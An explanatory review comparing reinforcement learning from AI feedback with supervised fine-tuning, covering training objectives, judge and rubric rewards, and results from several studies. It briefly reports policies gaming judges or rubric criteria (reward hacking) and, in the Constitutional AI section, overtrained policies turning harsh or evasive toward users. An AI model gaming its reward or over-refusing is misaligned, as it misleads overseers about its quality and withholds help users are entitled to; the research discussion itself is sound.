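# Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback Compared with Supervised Fine-Tuning

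## The two training methods and the baselines they are compared with

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The pre-trained model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) gives the example of a model that responds to a question with more questions, because its training text contains lists of questions. Developers therefore train the model again, on a smaller scale, to follow instructions and give useful answers.

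Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce answers that a person or another model has written. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the model writes its own answers, a language model compares or scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. RLAIF grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people do the comparing, and the term goes back to Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022. Much of RLAIF's appeal is its lower cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as labels from people.

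SFT is usually the first stage of an RLAIF pipeline, and researchers also use it as the baseline for evaluating RLAIF. Papers use the term "SFT" for several quite different models.

### One prompt through both methods

Take the prompt "Why does the Moon have phases?" In SFT, a teacher (a person or a model) supplies the answer: "The Sun always lights half of the Moon, and as the Moon circles the Earth we see more or less of that half." Training goes through this answer token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the teacher used. Over the whole answer this adds up to the negative log-likelihood:

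$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the teacher's answer, and $\pi_\theta$ the probability distribution over answers given by the model with parameters $\theta$. If the model gives "Sun" a probability of 0.2 after "The", that token adds 1.61 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds only 0.69. A model that gives all 32,000 tokens equal probability, using the vocabulary size in Patel's example, would have a loss of about 10.37 per token. The loss does not rank answers, so training makes the teacher's mistakes more likely in the same way as its good explanations.

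RLAIF needs no written answer. It begins from a model that can already answer after a fashion, the starting checkpoint, which has usually been through SFT. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model in training is the policy. The policy samples several answers to the prompt, say these two:

- Answer A: "As the Moon orbits the Earth, we see more or less of the half that the Sun is lighting."
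- Answer B: "As the Moon orbits the Earth, the Earth's shadow covers more or less of it."

Answer B makes a common mistake, since the Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses, not phases. A second language model, the judge, reads the answers and either picks the better one or gives each a score. If the judge favours A, the training algorithm raises the probability of A and lowers that of B. The policy then samples again. Training normally reinforces only the policy's own answers, so its success depends a good deal on coverage, meaning how far the samples include good answers.

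*DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes both kinds of training as one formula, in which each update is a weighted sum of the gradients of the log-probabilities of the tokens in a set of answers. In SFT, the answers come from a fixed dataset and the weight is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the answers come from the current policy and the weight depends on the reward. This weight can be negative, which makes the answer less likely, whereas SFT can only raise the probability of what is in the dataset.

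### From a preference to an update

A judge that picks A over B has produced a preference, while most reinforcement learning algorithms need a number for each answer. The usual bridge is a reward model, $r_\phi(x,y)$: a language model with a single numerical output in place of its usual word predictions. To fit it to preferences, researchers borrow the Bradley-Terry model from the statistics of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that answer $y_w$ beats answer $y_l$ to $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The loss is again a negative log-likelihood, this time of the judge's choices:

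$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the Moon answer A one point above B, the implied chance that A wins is 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If it wrongly scores A one point below B, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons identify only relative rewards, so a score of 4 has meaning only in comparison with other scores.

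With a reward in hand, the standard objective for the policy is expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint:

$$\max_{\theta} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the starting checkpoint. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, its log ratio is 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty subtracts 0.23 from the reward. The penalty is needed because the reward is a proxy, and a reward model is at best accurate on answers like those it was trained on. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the penalty as a way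 of keeping the policy close to such answers. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Raising $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference and gives the reward less influence.

Most work on this objective uses one of three algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), samples answers and weights each token by its advantage, which is roughly how much better the answer scored than expected. A separate network, the value model, estimates the expected score. PPO then clips the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the policy sampled it, so that the objective stops improving once the ratio has moved more than a set fraction from 1 in the favourable direction. Clipping limits how far the policy moves in each step, while the KL penalty, which in PPO is usually part of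 the reward, limits its total distance from the starting model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, drops the value model, typically a network about as large as the policy. Instead, it samples a group of answers to each prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers to the Moon prompt score 8, 6, 6 and 4. Their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the best answer becomes more likely, the worst becomes less likely and the middle two have no effect. If all four had scored 6, the prompt would have contributed nothing to the reward part of the update. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question and put the KL term directly into the loss, with a coefficient of 0.04.

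Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with both the separate reward model and sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues began from the same KL-penalised objective, whose best policy has a closed-form solution, and turned it into a loss on preference pairs:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

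Here $h(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the answer has become since the start of training. The formula is the Bradley-Terry loss with $\beta h(y)$ in place of the reward. When training begins, the policy and the reference are identical, so $h$ is zero for every answer and the loss is 0.69 on every pair. Each update then raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with a stronger effect on pairs that the policy's implicit reward still ranks incorrectly. DPO is not strictly reinforcement learning, since the pairs usually come from a fixed dataset, but it optimizes the same objective using the same AI labels, and RLAIF in the wide sense includes it.

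### Where the reward comes from

Saying that an AI provides the feedback leaves open how a judgement becomes a number, and there are three common arrangements.

In the oldest form of RLAIF, a judge model labels pairs of answers and a reward model learns from the labels. Lee and colleagues gave their judge, Google's PaLM 2 Large, a text and two candidate answers and asked which answer was better. They used the probabilities it assigned to the tokens "1" and "2" as a graded label, such as 0.6 against 0.4. Because the order of the candidates can bias a language model's choice, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. A reward model built on the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small then learned to predict these labels and scored the policy's answers during training. The reward model can become outdated because it learned from the initial policy's answers, and the policy's later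 answers may look quite different. One remedy, used in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), is to have a stronger model grade fresh answers at fixed intervals, for example every few hundred steps, and train the reward model on the new grades.

The judge can also score each answer directly. In Lee and colleagues' version, called direct RLAIF, the judge rates an answer from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked a judge whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct, sampled its verdict eight times and used the share of favourable verdicts as the reward. Direct scoring needs no separate reward model, which could become outdated,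 but the judge has to read every sampled answer and its errors directly affect the reward.

In the third arrangement the judge marks an answer against a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from a reference answer, with labels running from "Essential" to "Pitfall". Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. For each criterion $k$ with weight $w_k$, the judge returns $g_k = 1$ if the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if not, and the reward is

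$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A rubric for the Moon prompt might include 5 points for stating that we see varying parts of the sunlit half, 3 for mentioning the orbit, and −4 for blaming the Earth's shadow. Answer A earns all 12 points. Answer B mentions the orbit but blames the shadow, and scores 3 out of 12, or 0.25. If the judge wrongly credited B with the point about the sunlit half as well, the reward would rise to 0.67. A bad answer that the judge accepts or scores highly, as here, is called a false positive.

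*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats rubrics and the constitutions of Constitutional AI as the same kind of object, except that a constitution holds principles for all prompts, while a rubric adapts its criteria to one. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) is a recent example of the constitutional approach, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks every answer against a constitution and GRPO trains on the result. These methods all differ from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, not an AI judge, checks the answer, for example against a known solution. Where such a check exists, it provides a useful upper limit on what an AI judge could achieve.

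### Teacher, judge and evaluator

A strong language model can have three roles in an experiment. The teacher writes answers for the policy to imitate, the judge provides the feedback used in training, and the evaluator compares the finished models. People or automatic checkers can also fill some of these roles. Papers use different terms for the roles, and "critic" and "verifier" are both common names for the judge.

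In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 in all three roles. It wrote answers to prompts from ShareGPT, a set of user conversations with ChatGPT, and labelled pairs of answers for DPO. It was also the evaluator in AlpacaEval, a test that compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The share of comparisons the model wins is its win rate. To favour RLAIF, the researchers used the same prompt template for labelling and evaluation. A policy trained on GPT-4's preferences is then judged by an evaluator with the same preferences, so any shortfall is hard to attribute to a mismatch between the two.

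Other experiments separate the roles. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, the teacher is gpt-oss-20b, answering with the constitution in its instructions, and the judge is a Claude model. For summarisation, Lee and colleagues used human-written summaries in place of a teacher model, PaLM 2 as judge and people as evaluators. Mahmoud and colleagues separated the judge from the evaluator. During training, one model marked answers against a rubric to give the proxy reward, the score that the policy is trained to raise. A panel of three stronger models from different companies marked the same answers against the same rubric, but the policy never trained on the panel's marks. A more trusted score that is held out of training is called a reference score ("gold score" in older papers). Mahmoud and colleagues state explicitly that this score is still not the truth, and report that their panel members agree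 with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

### Four models called "SFT"

The simplest baseline is the checkpoint from which training starts. Lee and colleagues report RLAIF's win rate over "SFT", their name for the policy before reinforcement learning. For the dialogue tasks, this is an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 model with no further task-specific fine-tuning. Mahmoud and colleagues also compare the trained policy with its starting model, which is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the main runs, but they call it the base model.

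Another baseline is SFT on a weaker teacher's answers. The original ShareGPT answers came from GPT-3.5, so a model that imitates them learns nothing from GPT-4, unlike a model trained on GPT-4's feedback. In the experiments of Sharma and colleagues, the SFT baseline is distinct from the starting checkpoint even when both have the same teacher, though the two are easy to confuse. The RLAIF policy did SFT on 10% of the prompts and used the other 90% for feedback, whereas the SFT baseline imitated answers to all of them.

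Another baseline is SFT on the judge model's own answers. GPT-4 writes an answer to every prompt and the policy learns to imitate it, with no feedback stage. People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write one, which is a good reason to collect preferences from them. Sharma and colleagues observe that comparing may take a language model more computation than writing, because it has to process two full answers as well as the prompt. One reason to include this baseline is therefore that anyone with access to a strong judge could have had it write answers instead.

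Finally, some baselines imitate human or expert answers. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their summarisation baseline on summaries from Reddit, so it belongs in this group as well as among the starting checkpoints. The strength of these baselines depends on the writers. Sharma and colleagues conjecture that people asked to produce answers in bulk may write worse answers than the ones they would prefer, which would make SFT on human answers easier to beat than SFT on GPT-4's. They suggest this to explain why RLHF has such a good record against SFT.

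### Two senses of "worse"

"RLAIF was worse than SFT" can therefore mean two things. Either the feedback left the policy worse than the starting checkpoint, or the same strong AI would have produced a better model by writing answers for SFT. The second can be true even if RLAIF improved the policy. For example, a judge's feedback might raise a checkpoint's win rate from 50% to 60%, while SFT on that judge's answers reaches 65%. A paper that reports only one baseline would show either the improvement or the shortfall, but not both.

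| Comparison | Judge | Evaluator | RLAIF is compared with | Sense of "worse" tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, summarisation | PaLM 2 | People | Starting checkpoint, fine-tuned on human summaries | Worse than the start |
| Lee and colleagues, dialogue | PaLM 2 | People | Starting checkpoint, instruction-tuned | Worse than the start |
| Sharma and colleagues, GPT-3.5 answers | GPT-4 or Claude | Same model as the judge | SFT on a weaker teacher's answers | Close to "worse than the start" |
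| Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 or Claude answers | GPT-4 or Claude | Same model as the judge | SFT on the judge's own answers | Worse than imitation |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B | Panel of three stronger models | Starting checkpoint | Worse than the start |
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Answer checker | Earlier checkpoints of the same run, and training with verifiable rewards | Worse than the start, or than a later peak |

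Imitating the judge's answers is a serious alternative to RLAIF mainly when the judge can write much better answers than the policy can. In some experiments it can't. Lee and colleagues used the same checkpoint as judge and initial policy when they ran direct RLAIF for helpful dialogue, and a model gains nothing, on average, from imitating unfiltered samples of its own answers. Kenton and colleagues chose a judge weaker than the policy would become. The judge solved about 67% of the validation problems on its own, and the policy started only slightly below that, so imitating the judge would probably have left the policy's accuracy close to where it started.

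## Experiments in which AI feedback beat supervised fine-tuning

Much of the evidence favouring RLAIF comes from four papers published in 2022 and 2023. Their models are long out of date, but their experimental designs are still relevant. Each paper compares AI feedback with a particular kind of SFT, and the importance of a win depends on that baseline.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without using any human labels for harmfulness. They started with a model trained on human feedback only to be helpful. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, this model recommends an app. The researchers then had it criticise its answer using a written principle and rewrite it. The rewritten answer advises against hacking because it invades the neighbour's privacy. They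 repeated this process four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on all the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers. This first stage is SFT on answers that an AI wrote and revised.

The RL stage started from the fine-tuned model, which wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge model then chose between them according to a principle, such as which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge was a pre-trained model in one version and, in another, a helpful model of the kind that had written the revisions, which reasoned step by step before choosing. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it to provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

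Crowdworkers then talked to the models two at a time and picked the better answer at each turn. The researchers converted the picks into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64%. After SFT alone, the model was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than one trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. After the RL stage, it was less harmful than both, without losing much helpfulness.

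Not all of this improvement can be attributed to AI feedback, because the RL stage also used human labels for helpfulness and nearly a million extra prompts, neither of which the SFT stage had. But the gain in harmlessness can fairly be attributed to it, since a model produced every harmlessness label. The evidence that AI feedback beat human feedback is weaker. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, but their human training labels came from an earlier period when workers had tended to reward evasion. This problem mostly doesn't affect the comparison with the SFT checkpoint, which was trained on revisions that were also rarely evasive.

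Bai and colleagues also found that training for too long made the policies too harsh with users, or led them to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to harmful prompts. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did softening the labels. A judge that reasons step by step nearly always assigns an answer a probability close to 0% or 100%, and the policies became less extreme when the researchers forced these probabilities into the range from 40% to 60%.

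### Human raters on summaries and dialogue

The reward model in Constitutional AI learned from both human and AI labels, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of AI labels. Lee and colleagues did this by training one policy on PaLM 2 Large's preferences (RLAIF) and another on human preferences (RLHF), both starting from PaLM 2 Extra-Small. People ranked the policies' answers, except on the harmlessness task, where they rated each answer separately. They judged 88% of the RLAIF policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT.

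Raters preferred RLAIF to SFT 71% of the time on summarisation and 63% of the time on helpful dialogue. RLHF did about equally well against SFT, and when raters compared RLAIF with RLHF directly, they had no significant preference on either task. In their 2026 review, Liu and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that AI labels can match human labels at a much lower cost. That finding compares sources of labels, and a policy can match RLHF without being better than the best available SFT.

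Length accounts for a good part of RLAIF's win on summaries. The RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters and the SFT summaries 132, and raters tend to prefer longer ones. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then used it to predict their choice between summaries of equal length. They call the method imperfect because it relies on the regression capturing how length affects preference.

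| Comparison | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over SFT, summarisation | 71% | 59% |
| RLHF over SFT, summarisation | 73% | 61% |
| RLAIF with a same-size judge over SFT, summarisation | 68% | 59% |
| Direct RLAIF over SFT, summarisation | 74% | 65% |
| RLAIF over SFT, helpful dialogue | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF over SFT, helpful dialogue | 64% | 61% |

The correction removes more than half of the 21-point margin on summaries but hardly changes the dialogue result. The harmless rate rises slightly, from 88% to 91%. On the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, neither RLAIF nor RLHF meaningfully improves on SFT after the correction.

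A judge need not be stronger than the policy to improve it. The same-size judge in the table is PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the same model family and size as the policy. It judged poorly, agreeing with human preferences 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large, and picking the summary in the same position in 56% of pairs after the researchers swapped the two. The policy trained on its labels still beat SFT, and after the length adjustment it won by as much as the policy trained with the large judge.

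Direct scoring by the small judge, without a reward model, did even better. Raters preferred the resulting policy to the one trained with a reward model from the same-size judge 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model reproduces the judge's preferences imperfectly and also becomes outdated. On helpful dialogue, direct scoring beat SFT 66% of the time, even though the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint.

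How impressive these wins are depends on the SFT models. The summarisation baseline was trained to imitate Reddit summaries, which are not a high standard. In a direct comparison, raters preferred the RLAIF summaries to the Reddit ones 79% of the time. No model in the experiment was trained to imitate summaries by PaLM 2 Large instead. For dialogue, the RLAIF policy was trained on prompts from the dialogue datasets, but the instruction-tuned baseline was not.

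The procedure for choosing the final policy also helped RLAIF. Lee and colleagues picked four checkpoints with high rewards, had a language model compare each with the SFT model, and read a dozen examples before choosing a checkpoint. This is sensible, but it means the win rates come from a policy selected partly for beating SFT.

### AI labels in open models

Academic and open-source groups began using AI labels in 2023, largely to avoid paying for human ones. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built a simulator that replaced human annotators with language models at about a fiftieth of the cost. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 instructions with answers from text-davinci-003, a 2022 OpenAI model, and then applied various methods of learning from preferences. They used 13 combinations of models and prompts as simulated annotators, and reversed a random quarter of the training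 labels to imitate human inconsistency.

The same 13 annotators, now without the reversals, compared every model with text-davinci-003. The SFT model won 36.7% of these comparisons, while PPO and DPO both won 46.8%. SFT on a larger set of 52,000 examples still won only 39.2%.

The PPO policy trained on the noisy simulated labels led the SFT model by ten points in the simulated evaluation, but human evaluators gave it a win rate of 43%, against 44% for the SFT model. When Dubois and colleagues trained PPO on labels from a single, consistent GPT-4 annotator, its win rate with human evaluators rose to 50%, and with human labels it reached 55%. The 50% is the fairer measure of AI feedback, because the noisy annotators were designed to reproduce the difficulties of human data, not to train the best possible model. PPO also made the answers much longer, and both the crowdworkers and the simulated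 annotators liked longer answers.

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, soon used GPT-4's labels to train a widely used open model. They first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from a variety of models that GPT-4 had scored. They used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one. GPT-4 also evaluated the results, in AlpacaEval and in MT-Bench, where it rates answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10.

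One epoch of DPO, a single pass through the data, raised the MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 7.00. The AlpacaEval win rate went from 85.7% to 86.1%, well within its margin of error. The released model, trained with three epochs of DPO, reached 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.6% on AlpacaEval. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours long answers that may be wrong, as well as models trained on its outputs.

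DPO could not replace the initial SFT. When DPO was applied directly to the pre-trained Mistral model, the model scored only 4.76 on MT-Bench and had trouble even with the format of a conversation. After more than one epoch of SFT, however, prolonged DPO made the model worse.

*Zephyr* includes one further baseline that comes close to a fair comparison. Tunstall and colleagues trained the SFT model for another epoch on UltraFeedback, using only the answer that GPT-4 had scored highest for each prompt. They write that this had no impact, but in their results the MT-Bench score fell to 6.19 and the AlpacaEval win rate to 78.5%. Dubois and colleagues had similarly continued SFT on the preferred answer in each simulated pair, and the win rate stayed at 36.6%. In both cases, preferences were more useful for a method that also learns from the rejected answers. But GPT-4 had only selected the UltraFeedback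 answers from other models' outputs, so the *Zephyr* baseline did not test imitation of GPT-4's own answers.

### Expert answers and rubric rewards

Newer experiments often replace preferences with rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pre-trained model without instruction tuning, on health questions. The SFT baseline imitated answers by experts, a higher standard than text from Reddit. The other policies learned through GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The researchers evaluated the models on HealthBench, in which a GPT-4 model grades answers against criteria written by clinicians.

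| Model | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 0.082 |
| SFT on expert answers | 0.204 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as released | 0.236 |
| RL, plain score from 1 to 10 | 0.239 |
| RL, score from 1 to 10 with a reference answer | 0.317 |
| RL, AI-written rubrics without reference answers | 0.320 |
| RL, human-written rubrics | 0.348 |
| RL, AI-written rubrics based on reference answers | 0.359 |

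The scores for the untrained and instruction-tuned models come from a companion experiment on a 1,000-question subset of HealthBench. In that experiment, the policy with a plain judge was trained on a different set of medical prompts and scored 0.249.

Every form of AI feedback beat SFT in this experiment, but the plain judge won by only a small margin. SFT on expert answers had already achieved most of the improvement over the starting score of 0.082. The policy trained on plain scores finished about level with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the SFT baseline was weaker than the ordinary instruction-tuned release of the same model. A comparison that started from that release might have shown little or no gain from the plain judge.

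Policies scored much higher when their judge had more information. Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score from 0.239 to 0.317, which suggests that a good answer can be more useful for grading than for imitation. Rubrics based on reference answers added a further 0.04. Rubrics written without reference answers led to a score only 0.003 higher than the judge with a reference answer did, so the paper's claim that even its weakest rubric method was significantly better than that judge is too strong.

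Part of the advantage over SFT may come from the evaluation. HealthBench awards points for each criterion an answer meets, and a rubric reward trains the policy to earn the same kind of points. An expert's answer may be sound and still miss some of the criteria. If a policy met the listed criteria but neglected everything else, its score would not show the neglect.

*Rubrics as Rewards* also reports results on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with fixed correct answers, but does not include an SFT model in that comparison. The policy trained on plain scores answered 34.1% correctly, compared with 30.3% for the untrained model and 36.0% for the instruction-tuned release. The best rubric-trained policy reached 38.6%, but the standard deviation between runs was about four points, too large to establish that it beat the instruction-tuned release.

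In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used rubric rewards to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on technical questions. They used GPT-OSS-120B to turn about 100,000 scientific and technical documents into questions, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria. Llama answered without seeing the source passage. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, saw both the passage and the rubric and could give partial credit for each criterion. After GRPO training, Llama earned 71.7% of the available points on new questions.

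The same judge supplied the training rewards and awarded these points, so the 71.7% measures how well the policy meets that judge's preferences on new questions. Bhattarai and colleagues also report gains on four mathematics and science benchmarks whose answers do not depend on the judge, but those gains are over the original Llama model. They compare the policy with a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama only on questions like those used in training.

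*RubricHub* (2026) uses a judge first for SFT and then for reinforcement learning (RL). Several models answer each prompt, the judge scores the answers against a rubric, and the best answer goes into the SFT data if its score exceeds a threshold. The RL stage then uses the same rubrics. Because the SFT checkpoint already benefits from the judge's scores, improving on it is a harder test for RL than improving on a checkpoint trained on unfiltered answers.

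### Which baselines lost

Almost none of these studies compared RLAIF with SFT on the judge's own answers, though two came close. In the version of Constitutional AI with step-by-step reasoning, a helpful model of the same kind both wrote the revisions for SFT and judged the pairs. In Lee and colleagues' direct scoring of dialogue, the judge was the policy's starting checkpoint. These results show that a policy can improve from a model's judgments when imitating that model's answers would help little. They don't cover the case where the judge writes much better answers than the policy, as in *Zephyr*, where GPT-4 supplied the scores and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers to imitate. Sharma and colleagues tested that case directly in 2024.

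| Study | Judge | Evaluator | Baseline that AI feedback beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Pre-trained or helpful model | Crowdworkers | Starting checkpoint, fine-tuned on a helpful model's revised answers |
| Lee and colleagues, summarisation | PaLM 2 Large or Extra-Small | People | Starting checkpoint, fine-tuned on Reddit summaries |
| Lee and colleagues, dialogue | PaLM 2 Large or Extra-Small | People | Starting checkpoint, instruction-tuned only |
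| Dubois and colleagues | GPT-4 | Crowdworkers | Starting checkpoint, fine-tuned on a weaker teacher's answers |
| Tunstall and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Starting checkpoint, fine-tuned on a weaker teacher's answers; further SFT on the answers GPT-4 scored highest |
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 model with clinicians' criteria | SFT on expert answers |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction-tuned model |

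## What happened when supervised fine-tuning was given the stronger teacher

*Zephyr* and similar open models first imitated answers from GPT-3.5 only, then trained on feedback from the stronger GPT-4. If a model improved in the feedback stage, it might have learned something from preferences that it could not learn by imitation, or it might simply have been learning from GPT-4 for the first time. Sharma and colleagues separated these explanations by having GPT-4 write the answers for SFT as well.

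### One set of prompts for every method

The researchers filtered ShareGPT down to about 46,000 single-turn prompts and used them to train pre-trained models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families. Besides GPT-3.5's original answers, they used answers from GPT-4 and from Claude v1, an early Anthropic model.

A tenth of the prompts was enough for the SFT stage of RLAIF, because Llama 7B had improved quickly with the first SFT examples and only slightly with the rest. For each remaining prompt, the researchers paired one answer from the teacher with one from the SFT checkpoint, and the judge picked the better one. RLAIF normally compares two of the policy's own answers, but the mixed pairs produced better models. The researchers then used DPO to train the policy on these preferences, with $\beta$ at 0.05.

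When GPT-3.5 is the teacher, the preference pairs contain nothing that GPT-4 wrote. The policy learns only which of two weaker answers GPT-4 preferred, or at most one bit per prompt. SFT on GPT-4's answers trains the policy on up to several hundred tokens of GPT-4's writing for the same prompt.

### Feedback against imitation of the judge

GPT-4's feedback improved the models over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, often by more than 10 points of AlpacaEval win rate. Llama 7B was the exception and gained much less. So far this agrees with the earlier studies of open models.

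SFT on GPT-4's answers, with no feedback stage, then matched or beat the RLAIF policies for every base model. It did so even though GPT-4's preferences also determined the win rates, which should have favoured DPO.

Sharma and colleagues also gave the RLAIF policies the stronger teacher. These policies imitated GPT-4 on the first 10% of the prompts and then learned from pairs that each contained a GPT-4 answer. They started from a much better checkpoint but did little or no better than models trained by SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

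The pattern held when Claude replaced GPT-4 as judge and evaluator. SFT on Claude's answers did at least as well as SFT on GPT-3.5's answers followed by feedback from Claude. When Claude also wrote the answers for the initial SFT, feedback did not improve Llama 7B, which did worse than the version trained only by SFT on Claude's answers.

To check whether the result depended on DPO, the researchers ran PPO on Mistral 7B after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. They trained a reward model on the same GPT-4 preferences, and it predicted GPT-4's choice in 84% of held-out pairs. The table shows how much each method raised the win rate over the checkpoint fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers.

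| Further training of Mistral 7B | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|
| PPO with GPT-4's feedback, worst of five settings | −0.9 |
| PPO with GPT-4's feedback, best of five settings | +3.36 |
| DPO with GPT-4's feedback | +14.43 |
| SFT on GPT-4's answers instead | about +20 |

With 805 instructions, a win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so SFT's lead over DPO is probably real, but the small loss in the worst PPO setting could easily be due to chance. To save computation, Sharma and colleagues ran PPO with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They expect that the limited compute explains much of the gap between PPO and DPO.

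### How far the result reaches

In the paper's abstract, the researchers attribute the gains from feedback "virtually entirely" to the weak SFT teacher. In the discussion section, they make a "limited claim" that replacing people with an AI in the RLHF recipe may be a poor use of that AI, in both performance and cost. They expect AI feedback to work well when the sampled answers include good ones and the labels are accurate, and note that it can serve aims other than instruction following, such as safety.

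They do not extend the claim to human feedback, because RLHF's advantage over SFT is well documented, and because people, unlike GPT-4, may lack the time or knowledge to write the answers they prefer.

The experiment has several limits. The models date from 2023. A prompt and its answer together could not exceed 512 tokens, which rules out long conversations and long chains of reasoning. The researchers tried three learning rates for SFT and only one for DPO, which slightly favoured SFT. They also collected the DPO pairs once, before training, and the teacher wrote half the answers in them. Only the low-budget PPO runs had the policy generate new answers throughout training, as RLAIF in the narrow sense requires.

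Another concern is that the same model was teacher, judge and evaluator. If it rates answers higher when they resemble its own, the evaluation favours SFT on those answers. The Claude experiments do not resolve this concern, because Claude evaluated the models fine-tuned on its answers.

### When preference training becomes imitation

The small gain from feedback after SFT on GPT-4's answers may have a mathematical explanation. At the start of DPO, the policy and the reference are identical, and the gradient of the loss on one pair is

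$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

If the teacher's answer always wins and the rejected answer is always sampled from the policy, the second term averages to zero, because the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to 1. The remaining term is the SFT gradient on the teacher's answer, multiplied by $\beta/2$, so DPO begins as SFT on the preferred answers.

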